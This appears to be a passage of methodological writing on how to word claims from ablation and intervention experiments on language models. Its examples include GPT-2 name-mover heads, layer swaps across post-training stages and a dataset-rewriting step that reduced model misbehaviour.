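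Someone who zero-ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 small might report that these heads contribute little to the answer. It would be better to report that ablating them lowers the margin by 0.28 when the eight backup heads are intact and by 1.00 when the backup heads have already been ablated. A reader given only the first figure would not learn that the name movers write most of the answer in the intact network.

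Gupta and colleagues provide a good example of how to word claims about larger groups of heads. In their October study, models became more susceptible to misleading cues between an earlier stage of post-training and the final reinforcement learning. They report that swapping the attention in six middle layers "moves most of the stage difference". This wording describes the result of an intervention without implying that the other layers are responsible only for the remainder, since swapping a different set of layers might also move most of the difference. They also swapped random layers to check whether any similar disturbance would have the same effect.

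Kutasov and colleagues write that having Claude rewrite the replies in a dataset, one of six steps in their pipeline, "accounts for a 19x reduction" in misbehaviour. A more precise version is: "With the other five steps in place, leaving out the rewriting raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%. We did not measure the effect of rewriting without the other steps." This version also gives both rates instead of their unstable ratio.
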